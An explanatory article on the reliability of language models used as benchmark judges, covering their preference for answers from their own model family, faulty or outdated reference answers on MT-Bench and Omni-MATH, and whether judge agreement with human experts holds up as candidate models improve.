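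The ratio also compares one judge across different candidates, as the obvious test of family preference does. A strong model's mistakes are harder for any judge to spot, so some of GPT-5's ratio may reflect how subtle its failures are. Subtlety can't be the whole explanation, because the small model Qwen 3 4B, which presumably makes cruder mistakes, still had a ratio of 2.2. Pombal and colleagues report that the preference remains after they control for item difficulty and judge quality. But it remains unclear how much of the 20-fold figure is particular to GPT-5 as a judge.

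Other tasks gave smaller or opposite results. On instructions such as "no commas", which a program can also check, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were clearly above 1. On HealthBench's medical criteria, Pombal and colleagues had to use the majority vote of five judges in place of ground truth. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.5 and overstated its own score by about 4 points. The two Llama 4 judges had ratios of 0.7 and 0.8, so they judged their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

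### GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard v2.0

Arena-Hard v2.0 replaced the first version of the benchmark when top models were scoring above 90%. It has new prompts, mainly on coding and mathematics, and a stronger baseline, OpenAI's o3-mini. Its leaderboard has rankings from two judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a team at Nvidia explains why it chose the Gemini judge. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, the top seven models were all from OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next, only slightly ahead of the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Yet human voters on Chatbot Arena ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and GPT-4.1-mini 34th in September 2025. When Gemini was the judge, it placed two OpenAI models above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

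This is good evidence that the choice of judge changed the ranking, but weaker evidence of how biased each judge was. Chatbot Arena's voters see different prompts and may reward a different style. The Gemini judge may have favoured its own family too, even though it didn't put its own answers first.

The baseline may have added to the effect. Every model is compared with o3-mini, so if GPT-4.1 favours OpenAI's writing, it favours the baseline too. That advantage roughly cancels when the other model is also from OpenAI, but not when it comes from another developer. In a pairwise benchmark whose baseline is related to the judge, family preference may therefore show up mostly as low scores for other developers. AlpacaEval has the same arrangement, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and a judge based on the same model.

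### Weak and null results

Some studies find little or no family preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) report only minor family biases when Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 judged story feedback written mostly by smaller models from the same families. The same three judges favoured their own families by 3.4 to 8.4 points in Awuni and colleagues' panel. The preference may vary by task, though the two studies may have measured it differently.

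*CAREBench* (2026), a test of models' safety for children, used a panel of judges that also graded their own answers. The paper recalculated the results with each judge separately and found no strong pattern of judges reporting fewer failures for their own families. The comparison between models also changed little relative to the variation between repeated runs. This rules out an effect as large as the one on Arena-Hard v2.0, but the variation between runs could hide judges favouring their own families by a few points.

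### Recognition and familiar wording

Judges may favour their own answers because they recognise their own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

Telling a judge who wrote a piece of work can affect its verdict. Chae and colleagues found that ten judges scored work about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own rather than another language model's, whether or not the label was correct. But benchmarks normally hide the author, so a judge would have to infer who wrote the work from the text.

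The medical study casts doubt on recognition as the main cause. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the name of the model behind each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. If judges favoured answers because they recognised them as their own, the names should have strengthened the effect. This result conflicts with the label experiment, possibly because a model doesn't connect its product name with itself.

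A judge could also prefer familiar wording without knowing who wrote it. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so researchers can measure how predictable the text is to that model. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the typical probability per token was about 50% for answers from the judge's own family and 25% for answers from other families. When they added this difference to their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61% but remained significant.

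The 61% figure doesn't show that familiar wording causes 61% of family preference, because something else, such as a shared way of organising answers, might make a text both more predictable and more attractive to the judge. To test for a cause, researchers would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

Chae and colleagues removed differences in wording by giving ten models the same list of 200 prewritten sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model made 30 selections of 20 sentences for a story. The models then scored all 300 selections without knowing which model had made each one. The choices still differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

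The average self-preference here was 0.003 points out of seven, after allowing for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. Before these adjustments, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

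Across all ten judges, the average effect was still not significant in a statistical model that let self-preference differ between judges. But the judges differed widely, so some may have favoured themselves while others disfavoured themselves. The result fits the idea that much of the preference depends on wording. Choosing sentences for a story may also be too unlike writing an answer to bring the preference out.

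### Shared mistakes and shared training

A judge can favour its own answers and those of related models because it makes the same mistakes, even if it has no preference for their style. Suppose a model misreads a programming problem and writes a program for the wrong task. If it misreads the problem again as a judge, it will probably pass the program. It would do the same if a person had written the program, but its own answers and those of similar models are the most likely to contain the mistake. The judge in Dorner and colleagues' Proposition 1 has the same weakness and accepts every wrong answer it would have given.

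*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found, as Awuni and colleagues summarise it, that judges favour functionally similar models, meaning models that behave like the judge. If so, the bias depends on how alike the two models' answers are rather than on which company made them. GPT-5's results on code fit this explanation, since the tests left little room for style to affect the correct verdict, but the results don't prove it.

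The right fix for this bias depends on its cause. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style might reduce a judge's preference for familiar wording, but it would not help when the judge and the model it is grading share a mistake.

Training can make models from different developers alike, because developers often train a new model on text that another model wrote. If the model that wrote the text later acts as the judge, the new model may benefit from having learned its wording, and perhaps its mistakes. Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem *preference leakage* in a paper of the same name. For example, a small company could train its chatbot on GPT-4.1's answers and then test it on a benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges. The leaderboard would treat the chatbot as unrelated to the judge, but its score might still get some of the boost that a model from the judge's own family would get.

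This also makes family preference harder to measure. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree through shared training data, and that measuring relatedness is still an open problem. If the "outside" judges are distant relatives of the candidate, they may share some of its family's preference, which would make the measured lift too small.

### What happens to a trend

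Suppose a judge adds 7 points to the win rate of every model in its family. If one of these models has a true win rate of 50% and its successor has 60%, the measured rates are 57% and 67%. Both are 7 points too high, but the measured gain of 10 points is correct. On HealthBench, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades newer OpenAI models, a constant bias of this kind would therefore raise OpenAI's scores without changing how fast they improve.

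A lift can't stay constant in percentage points as scores approach 100%. It may be closer to a constant multiple of the odds of winning (wins divided by losses). In Awuni and colleagues' simplest model, coming from the judge's family multiplied those odds by 1.31. The table applies this multiplier to higher win rates than those in their experiment.

| Win rate without the lift | Win rate with the lift | Difference |
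|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.7% | 6.7 points |
| 80% | 84.0% | 4.0 points |
| 95% | 96.1% | 1.1 points |

Under this assumption, a family whose true score rises from 50% to 95% improves by 45 points, but by only 39.4 points when scored by its own judge. The shrinking lift makes the family's progress look slightly slower and slightly increases the compression at the top of the scale.

The bias distorts comparisons between model families more. The lift of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in AlpacaEval's top ten in May 2026, where the median gap was 1.1 points. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but a lift of about this size could reverse the order of closely ranked models from different families.

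It can also distort a chart of the best score over time, because the leading model doesn't always come from the same developer. Suppose the leader comes from the judge's family and has a true score of 60%, but the judge scores it at 67%. A few months later, a model from outside the family reaches 66%, and the judge scores it correctly. The chart shows no new record, although the best true score has risen by 6 points. If the judge's family then retakes the lead with a model whose true score is 68%, and the judge scores it at 75%, the record appears to jump 8 points with a single release.

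A change in the lift distorts the measured trend within one model family. If new candidates become more like the judge, perhaps because their developers train them on its answers, the lift grows. A true gain of 10 points looks like 15 if the lift rises from 2 points to 7. The lift shrinks if new candidates write and reason less and less like an older judge model, and a fall from 7 points to 2 would make the same gain look like 5.

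There is little evidence on how a lift changes over time. In the medical study's second experiment, the eight models held simulated consultations with patients, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first after two turns and last after eight. Its lift over the outside judges fell only from 0.62 places to 0.41, even though the share of rivals it ranked below itself fell from 73% to 30%. So a lift can persist despite a large change in the candidate's relative quality, at least when the judge and the candidate are the same model.

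When a benchmark keeps the same judge for years, its results depend more on how that judge treats later models from its own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that grade descriptions of images and found that one of them, LLaVA-1.5-13B, tended to favour its successors, including LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. A judge can therefore favour related models released after it, but one judge is not enough to tell whether this preference grows or fades from one generation to the next.

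## Does giving the judge a reference answer solve the problem?

A judge that shares a candidate's mistakes needs an outside source to check answers against, and a reference answer can provide one. On MT-Bench's mathematics questions, giving GPT-4 reference answers cut its wrong acceptances from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. Benchmarks with very hard questions, such as Omni-MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, now give the judge a reference for every question.

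A judge with a reference answer only has to find the candidate's final answer and decide whether it means the same thing as the reference. It doesn't have to solve the problem, or even follow the candidate's reasoning closely enough to find a mistake. In the JudgeBench question about the noisy channel, a judge that knows the answer is 0.5 bits can reject 0.79 bits without understanding why the power limit includes the noise.

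Comparing an answer with a reference is usually much easier than solving the problem. For *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), 11 people checked the verdicts of a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, on this task. Their 3,212 labels agreed with its verdicts 97.5% of the time.

A reference answer helps only if it is right and the judge can recognise the same answer in a different form. Both conditions fail more often on hard questions.

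### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much references help judges on questions they can't answer themselves. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had experts write 160 new ones about business and finance, spending about an hour on each. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response against a verified solution, and the researchers dropped the 13% without a clear verdict.

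Five of the six models then each judged the responses without a reference, with its own reference, and with a reference written by a person. The table shows Cohen's kappa between three of the judges and the human graders, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
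| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its verdicts were only slightly better than chance. Writing its own reference didn't help, but a human reference raised kappa to 0.81. (This doesn't mean that GPT-4o grades best where it knows least, because kappa also depends on how many of the answers are right. On F1, another measure of accuracy, the two groups of questions scored 0.84 and 0.86 with a human reference.)

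The overall average hides this weakness because GPT-4o could answer about 70% of the questions. A harder benchmark would have more questions that GPT-4o can't answer, and those are also where a stronger candidate can show its advantage.

A good reference can matter more than a good judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that answered only half of the questions correctly, reached a kappa of 0.63 when given human-written references, while GPT-4o reached only 0.52 with references it had written itself. Krumdick and colleagues found the same result with a different set of prompts.

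A model can write the references, as long as they are correct. GPT-4o's own references worked about as well as human ones after people checked them and kept only the correct ones. Checking still costs money, but usually less than having people write every reference.

On average, the judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers. Human references also reduced this self-preference, while references written by the judge increased it.

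### References written by a model

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found 15 wrong or inconsistent.

One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives

$$\tfrac12\,\lvert 0(1-3) + (-1)(3-0) + 3(0-1)\rvert = \tfrac12\,\lvert -3-3\rvert = 3$$

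GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got 3 − 3 inside the absolute value bars, and concluded that the area was 0 and the three points lay on a line. A judge that relies on this reference will mark down every candidate that finds the right area.

Fifteen faulty references affect about 9% of MT-Bench's 160 turns. If the judge took five points off a correct answer on each of those turns, a perfect candidate's average would fall by nearly half a point out of 10.

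Arena-Hard's judge writes its own solution before it compares the two answers, rather than using a stored reference. This is close to the "own reference" condition in the table above, although Arena-Hard's judge writes the solution and the verdict in one response. The solution probably helps when the judge can answer the question, but when it can't, it is likely to compare the two answers with its own incorrect solution.

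This favours candidates that share the judge's mistake over those that answer correctly, as in Dorner and colleagues' Proposition 1. Many of Arena-Hard's prompts have no single right answer, which limits the effect, but it could decide the verdict on a mathematics or programming prompt.

### One answer key, two judges

*Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) collects 4,428 competition problems, many from olympiads, and uses their published answers as references. The team used GPT-4o as the main judge and trained a small, free model, Omni-Judge, as an alternative. The best candidate at the time, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 60.5%.

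By early 2026 the leading models scored around 85%. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the remaining 15% was due to model errors. A doctoral-level mathematician read all the problems twice and edited 647, for example to restore missing information. The mathematician also tagged 247 as unsuitable for this kind of grading, mostly because they asked for a proof or an estimate or relied on a picture. That left 4,181 cleaned problems with exact answers.

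Five frontier models wrote solutions to these problems. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini graded the same solutions against the same references. The table's last two columns show the score Omni-Judge gave minus the score GPT-5 mini gave, in percentage points, on the easiest and hardest quarters of the problems.

| Candidate | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Difference, easiest quarter | Difference, hardest quarter |
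|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

GPT-5 mini ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, three points ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking. Omni-Judge ranked Kimi first and Gemini third, almost level with GPT-5. GPT-5 mini probably wasn't favoring its own model family, because it scored Gemini 6.5 points higher than Omni-Judge did, but GPT-5 only about one point higher.

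For four of the five candidates, the judges differed most on the hardest problems. For GPT-5, the difference was equally large on the easiest and hardest problems, but in opposite directions. On the hardest quarter, Omni-Judge was stricter than GPT-5 mini towards Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, and more lenient towards GPT-5 and Kimi. So no single correction for strictness could turn one judge's ranking into the other's.

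To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 solutions on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the problem or its reference answer was faulty. By the published counts, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of the remaining cases and GPT-5 mini in 3, so Omni-Judge made 96.4% of these 84 errors. Its most common error was misjudging whether two answers were equivalent.

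That 96.4% applies only to cases where the judges disagreed, and they agreed on 92% of GPT-5's solutions. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge made about 270 mistakes (6.5% of its verdicts) that GPT-5 mini didn't make. Its accuracy on GPT-5's solutions could therefore have been as high as 93%.

GPT-5's score barely changed because Omni-Judge's mistakes mostly cancelled out. The totals imply that it rejected about 190 solutions that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. For Gemini, the first kind of mistake was far more common than the second. Ballon and colleagues conclude that Omni-Judge can't tell the models' abilities apart. The models' scores spanned 12 points under Omni-Judge, slightly more than under GPT-5 mini, but part of that spread came from Omni-Judge's mistakes.

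### A sum and its closed form

In one of the disagreements, the judge needed to do some mathematics to compare the answers. The problem asks for the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(a_i,\,2i-1)$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the numbers from 1 to $n$ in some order. The reference gives the answer as another sum, and GPT-5 gave a single formula:

$$\text{reference: } \sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\,2i-1) \qquad\qquad \text{GPT-5: } \left\lceil \frac{n(n+1)}{3} \right\rceil$$

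The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For $n=4$, the reference gives 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7. GPT-5's formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7.

To show that they always match, note that $2i-1$ grows with $i$ while $n+1-i$ shrinks. The first is no larger than the second as long as $i \le (n+2)/3$. Let $k$ be the largest whole number that satisfies this. The first $k$ terms of the sum are then the first $k$ odd numbers, which add up to $k^2$. The remaining terms count down from $n-k$ to 1. The total is

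$$k^2 + \frac{(n-k)(n-k+1)}{2}$$

If $n=3m$, then $k=m$ and the total is $m^2 + m(2m+1) = m(3m+1)$, which equals $n(n+1)/3$. The total also equals $n(n+1)/3$ when $n=3m+2$. If $n=3m+1$, the total exceeds $n(n+1)/3$ by $1/3$, which is the amount added by rounding up.

GPT-5 mini accepted the formula. Omni-Judge rejected it, on the grounds that GPT-5's answer included rounding up and the reference didn't.

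### Why Omni-Judge failed with the answer in front of it

The sum shows that comparing two answers can require some of the work of solving the problem, but that can't explain all of Omni-Judge's mistakes. In a problem about the height of a cone, the reference was $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\sqrt{93}}{6}$ and GPT-5 answered $\tfrac{3+\sqrt{93}}{6}$. These are equal because $\tfrac12$ is $\tfrac36$, but Omni-Judge marked the answer wrong.

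An exact-match program would have the same difficulty. When Gao and colleagues tried a rule-based checker on o1-mini's answers, it rejected 545 that GPT-4o accepted, about 12% of all the problems. They trained Omni-Judge to handle such cases, but it often failed to, and its design suggests several reasons why.

Omni-Judge is a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate about 17,600 of GPT-4o's verdicts. This training may teach a small model the format of a verdict more reliably than the algebra needed to reach it. On 100 human-labelled examples, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time and Omni-Judge 86%.

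The order in which a judge writes its verdict and reasoning may matter too. GPT-4o's grading reports give the candidate's final answer first, then the verdict, then the justification. Omni-Judge learned from these reports, so it presumably gives a verdict before working anything out. GPT-5 mini can reason before it replies, and the format Ballon and colleagues gave it also puts the reasoning before the verdict.

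Omni-Judge also learned mostly from wrong answers. The five models that supplied its training examples solved between 24% and 61% of Omni-MATH. A wrong answer is often easy to reject, as when the candidate answers 216 and the reference answer is 432. Right answers in an unfamiliar form are harder to judge, and strong candidates give more of them. Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o on 95.8% of answers by Mathstral 7B, which solved 19% of the problems, and on 91.8% of answers by o1-mini, a stronger candidate. But agreement was lowest, at 82.2%, for Llama 3.1 70B, another weak candidate, so the proportion of right answers can't be the only factor.

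In 2024, Omni-Judge ranked eight models in the same order as GPT-4o. The models' scores ranged from about 19% to 61%, so moderate errors rarely changed the order. Two years later, it ranked five models whose scores were within 11 points of each other, according to GPT-5 mini.

### Wrong, incomplete and outdated references

A better judge makes fewer mistakes of its own, so faulty references account for a larger share of the remaining errors. The mathematicians blamed GPT-5 mini for 12 of the 100 disagreements, but 9 of those 12 stemmed from errors in the dataset.

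References can fail in different ways. A *wrong* reference states something false, as with the triangle with no area. An *incomplete* reference is true but leaves out part of the answer or other right answers. An *outdated* reference was right when it was written but no longer is.

An incomplete reference caused one of GPT-5 mini's mistakes. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85, which is divisible by 17. The published solution correctly shows that the smallest pairs must contain a 1, but then treats those pairs as the only ones.

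GPT-5 found that there are infinitely many pairs, all of which satisfy $m^2+n^2=5(mn-1)$, and gave a rule for generating them. GPT-5 mini had instructions to treat the reference as correct, so it marked GPT-5's better answer wrong for including extra pairs. Omni-Judge accepted the answer only because it matched the reference's four pairs to pairs in GPT-5's answer and overlooked the rest.

The share of wrong references depends mainly on who wrote them and whether anyone checked them. Among MT-Bench's unchecked, model-written references, 15 of 40 were faulty. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) describes a system that automatically generates multiple-choice questions and filters them. A manual check of 80 questions found 3 with the wrong answer marked as correct and 3 with no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%. For the Omni-MATH problems that came from an online forum, Gao and colleagues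 had two people check each answer and dropped the inconsistent ones. In a final sample of 150, 97.3% were accurate, so about 4 were still wrong.

Ballon and colleagues found 11 wrong or incomplete references and 3 badly posed problems among their 100 sampled disagreements, but didn't count wrong and incomplete references separately. If the sample is typical, the 338 disagreements contain about 37 faulty references, or 0.9% of the 4,181 problems. The true share is probably higher, because the audit sampled only disagreements, and judges that both follow a wrong reference agree with each other.

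Some tasks have so many good answers that any single reference is incomplete. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Showing the judge the original article raised its precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that gain, perhaps because the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. For a summary or a travel blog post, the source material or a list of criteria may therefore be a better guide than a reference answer.

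In other cases the reference is correct but the grading method doesn't suit the question. One of the problems that Ballon and colleagues set aside asks for an estimate of how many numbers up to a million have a certain property. The exact count is 130,348, and GPT-5 answered 143,498. The competition's scoring rule would give that answer 18.4 points, compared with 25 for an exact one, but Omni-Judge compared the two numbers and gave no credit. In 28 of the 61 problems with pictures, GPT-5 correctly said it lacked enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

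Reference answers to questions about current facts can go out of date, unlike those in mathematics. The answer to "Which country hosted the most recent men's football World Cup?" was Qatar until the 2026 tournament in North America. A benchmark that still uses Qatar as its reference now penalises models that give the up-to-date answer and rewards those that answer Qatar.

Outdated references therefore distort a trend in a way other faulty references don't. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's references go out of date each year. A perfect candidate would score 100% in the first year but only 94% three years later. An older model would keep its score, because its answers went out of date along with the references.

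A reference answer won't go out of date if the question specifies a date. For example, "Which country hosted the 2022 World Cup?" will always have the same answer. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, has its judge check longer answers against evidence from the relevant date instead of the benchmark's own reference response.

### What a 5% error rate does to the top scores

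Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 5 of its reference answers are wrong, and the judge compares answers with the references without error. A candidate that answers every question correctly will contradict the 5 wrong references, so the ceiling on its score is 95%. If the judge instead failed to recognise 2% of matching answers, the ceiling would fall to 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%.

The lower ceiling does harm mainly when it affects candidates disproportionately. That is likely, because faulty references are probably more common on hard questions, where the people writing the answers make more mistakes. In the table, all three candidates answer the other 95 questions correctly.

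| Candidate's answers to the 5 questions with wrong references | True score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 100% | 95% |
| All wrong, but different from the reference | 95% | 95% |
| All wrong in the same way as the reference | 95% | 100% |

The first two candidates get the same score, although one is perfect and the other fails the hardest questions. The third scores highest because it repeats the reference's mistakes. It might do so by chance, or because a related model wrote the references, or because its training data included the benchmark's answers.

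When the share of wrong references is known, an unusually high score is therefore a warning sign. A candidate that scores 98% when 5% of the references are wrong must have reproduced at least some of the errors. Ballon and colleagues found a related sign of exposure to test answers. One Omni-MATH problem is to find the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem statement at a particular competition. GPT-5 gave the right answer, 22, without being given the competition's papers.

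A 5% error rate would have mattered little when the best score on Omni-MATH was 60%, but it could account for half of the best models' apparent mistakes when they score around 90%.

### Should a judge ever overrule its reference?

Judges are usually told that the reference answer is always correct, as in GPT-4o's grading prompt for Omni-MATH and the prompts in the *No Free Labels* study. This keeps grading consistent and preserves the main benefit of a reference, which is that the judge doesn't have to know the answer.

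Judges don't always follow the reference they are given. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges deliberately wrong references, so nearly every response should have failed the comparison, but the judges still accepted some. Most of these acceptances were mistakes, such as claiming that the response matched the reference when it didn't. In a few cases, though, the judge identified the reference as wrong and correctly accepted the response. GPT-4o did this when a reference had swapped the definitions of two financial products.

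A wrong reference answer can do more harm than none. Wrong references made judges reject many correct responses, but completely unrelated ones didn't. The judges could presumably ignore a reference about something else, but a reference with one mistake in it looks trustworthy.

The more accurate the candidate is, the more reason there is to suspect the reference when the two disagree. The table assumes 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong references, and a candidate that is as accurate on those 50 as on the rest. It counts the cases where the candidate and the reference disagree and one of them is right.

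| Candidate's true score | Candidate wrong, reference right | Candidate right, reference wrong | Share of cases where the reference is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 30 | 7% |
| 80% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

A judge that always follows the reference is right in 93% of these disputes when candidates score 60%, but in only half of them when candidates score 95%. If the faulty references are mostly on hard questions, where candidates are also less accurate, the figures in the last column would be somewhat lower but would still rise as candidates improve.

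This is a good reason to doubt the reference, but it doesn't by itself justify letting the judge overrule it. To overrule a reference correctly, the judge has to solve the problem, which the reference was meant to make unnecessary. In *No Free Labels*, judges without a reference did little better than chance when grading answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. A judge allowed to overrule references might reject a correct one because a wrong answer was well written.

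Weak candidates would benefit most from such mistakes. For the candidate at 80%, suppose the judge correctly overrules half of the 40 wrong references, which restores 20 marks. If it also accepts just over a tenth of the 190 wrong answers, it adds 20 marks that the candidate didn't earn. The judge then makes as many mistakes as before, but the candidate's score rises by four points. A candidate at 99% would gain about 25 deserved marks and only one undeserved mark.

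A safer approach is for the judge to follow the reference in its verdict and report any doubts separately. People can then check the disputed references, starting with those that several strong candidates contradict in the same way. This takes far less work than checking the whole benchmark. GPT-5 mini marked only about 420 of Gemini 3 Pro's 4,181 answers wrong, so an expert looking for faulty references that lowered Gemini's score would need to check only those. When the expert corrects a reference, every earlier candidate needs a new grade on that question, or only the newest models will benefit.

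## Does agreement between judges and human experts hold up as models improve?

There is very little direct evidence on whether agreement holds up as models improve. Researchers usually measure a judge's agreement with human experts once, when they release a benchmark, and then rely on that figure for as long as the benchmark is in use. The published figures also come from different tasks, experts and measures of agreement, so comparing them doesn't show whether agreement has changed.

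### What would have to be measured

Researchers could test whether a judge becomes less reliable as models improve by keeping the judge and the questions fixed and comparing its grades with experts' grades on a sample of answers from each new generation of models. A separate test, comparing each year's best judge with experts on that year's best answers, would show whether judges in general are improving enough to grade newer models.

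The comparisons over time described so far do neither, because they keep the answers fixed. The October 2026 check of HealthBench's judge reused responses from the original benchmark. JudgeBench scores rose from 57% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-6 Astra, but both models were judging pairs of answers that GPT-4o wrote in 2024.

Two experts would also have to grade the same answers each time, because raw agreement can fall even if the graders haven't changed. On GDPval, GPT-4o's work beat the human professional's in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5's did in 39%. Two graders who picked winners at random at those rates, with no ties, would agree on 78% of GPT-4o's comparisons (0.875² + 0.125²) but only 52% of GPT-5's. Agreement between experts falls for the same reason, so the size of that drop shows how much to expect agreement between judges and experts to fall.

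GDPval also comes closest to measuring how agreement varies with the strength of the candidate model. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated judge on GPT-5 and found that it agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. (When one grader chose a tie and the other a win, that counted as half an agreement.) Both agreement rates were highest for the weaker candidates. The judge did worse on capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' preference for their own answers. The effect of candidate strength is therefore hard to separate from the judge's preference for its own model family.

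Some larger sets of expert grades could support a better test by letting researchers compare how often a judge agrees with experts on weak models and on strong ones. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups totalling 135 physicians graded the same 11 models on 250 cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. Repeating this grading for every generation of models would be expensive.

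### Older judges, newer answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ran a controlled version of the first experiment, using exact answers instead of experts as the reference. Nine open models each answered olympiad-style mathematics problems 20 times. An older group of models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer group solved 42% to 50%. The researchers paired right and wrong answers from the same model and used the same questions for both groups.

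They then trained three small models as judges, using three training methods, once on the older group's answers and once on the newer group's. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer in both orders. The table averages the published scores over the three models and, for trained judges, over the three methods.

| Judge's training | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
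|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| On older models' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| On newer models' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. But the untrained models lost about as much on average, so outdated training probably isn't the whole explanation. The newer answers seem to have been harder for these models to judge even before training. The drop in untrained models matters for benchmarks such as HealthBench and Arena-Hard, which use general models as judges without training them on candidates' answers.

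Training judges on newer answers raised their accuracy on those answers in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 points. Their accuracy on older answers fell by only about one point, so they could still grade those reasonably well.

The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that depends more on knowledge, where the largest was 1.8 points. Judges nearly always did worse on questions that were not in their training data, in one case by 10.2 points, and this drop could be larger than the one caused by new candidates.

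The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size over several years. The models came out between June 2024 and March 2025, and the largest judge had 24 billion parameters. The pairs also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong.

### Grading against a stated answer

Agreement can be very high when the grader only has to compare an answer with one supplied as correct. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) therefore used trivia questions, so that any disagreement would mostly come from errors by the judge. Nine models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, answered 400 questions. Three people graded a sample of the answers, and their individual grades matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

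The thirteen judges were eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs. Even the best judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed with humans less than humans agreed with each other, by 8 points on Scott's pi (a measure closely related to Cohen's kappa, here multiplied by 100). The scores from the three best judges differed from human scores by up to 5 points.

Some judges that agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time still gave candidate models scores that were more than 10 points off. A judge's score for a model can't be off by more than its error rate on that model, so the 90% is presumably an average across models.

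The judges' rankings often matched the human rankings better than their scores matched the human scores. A program that accepted any response containing the reference answer had a Scott's pi of only 64, but its ranking of the nine candidates correlated 0.99 with the human ranking. It made many mistakes, but they affected the candidates in similar ways.

A much newer judge agreed closely with experts on harder work. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, such as producing a report from maps and building records. Each task has about 70 criteria that state the expected value or property, so the judge, GPT-6 Luna, doesn't have to redo the task. Three experts graded one frontier model's work on each of 50 tasks. The judge agreed with them 96.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% agreement among the experts themselves.

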